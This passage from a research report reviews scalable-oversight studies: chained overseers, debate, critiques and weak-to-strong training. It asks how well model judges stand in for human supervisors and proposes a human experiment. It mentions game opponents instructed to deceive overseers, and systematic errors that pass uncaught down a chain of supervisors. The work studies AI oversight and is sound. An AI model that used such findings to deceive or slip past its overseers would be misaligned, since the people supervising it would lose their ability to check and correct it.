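| None | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Smaller steps make each game easier for the overseer to win, but the overseer must win every one. A chain of steps therefore helps a great deal when the game favours the overseer and does harm when it doesn't. A developer would do better to look for a game that favours the overseer than to add steps to one that doesn't.

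Engels and colleagues calculated the results of chains without running one. Their formula assumes that failures at different steps are unrelated, and that a model which loses one game becomes a trustworthy overseer for the next. A systematic error that passes from each model to the next would break both assumptions. The games were simple, and the opponents had been instructed to deceive. Engels and colleagues suggest applying the same method to weak-to-strong training but did not try it, so there is no comparable estimate of how the performance of that approach declines as the gap grows.

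### From model supervisors to people

Most of this evidence uses a weak model in place of a person, which Burns and colleagues describe as an analogy. Researchers have tested some parts of the analogy with people:

| Finding | With models as supervisors | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Debate helps when the judge lacks the text | Yes | Yes |
| Debate helps when the judge can see everything | Often, if the judge is able enough | Two small pilots at New York University could not tell |
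| Critiques help evaluators find mistakes | Yes, for some pairs of models | Yes, for summaries and code |
| A student does better than the supervisor that labelled its data | Yes, in most tests | Not measured against a strong ceiling in these studies |
| Debates improve a supervisor's labels enough to improve its student | Small gains | Not tested in these studies |
| Weak critiques improve a strong model through training | Small gains, using correct answers | Not tested in these studies |
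| A chain of overseers beats a single step | Calculated only | Not tested in these studies |

Human and model judges matched most closely in Khan and colleagues' debates about stories the judges could not read, where both gained 28 points in accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' debates, though, people improved while some model judges got worse. Model judges can therefore be misleading substitutes for people, even on the simpler question of whether debate helps a judge.

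*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later summary of Elasky and colleagues' work, adds results on mathematics to those on code and logic. In mathematics, debate helped every pair of models except the weaker Qwen pair. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing whether the critic is more accurate than the judge, and whether the judge checks the critic's objections, before relying on debate. A developer could run the same tests with human judges.

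In the combined methods, the supervisors' training makes them even harder to compare with people. Lang and colleagues trained their supervisor models on thousands of debates with correct labels, which nobody could provide to people for a task beyond every expert's ability. The supervisors also came from the same model family as the student, so they may have shared more mistakes with it than a person would.

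A direct test with people would need four groups of trained models. Non-experts would label the same outputs with and without help, and researchers would train copies of one strong model on each set of labels, using either plain training or a weak-to-strong method. Experts would score both the labels and the trained models, but only at the end. If help made the labels more accurate but the trained models no better, it would probably have removed mistakes that training could already correct.
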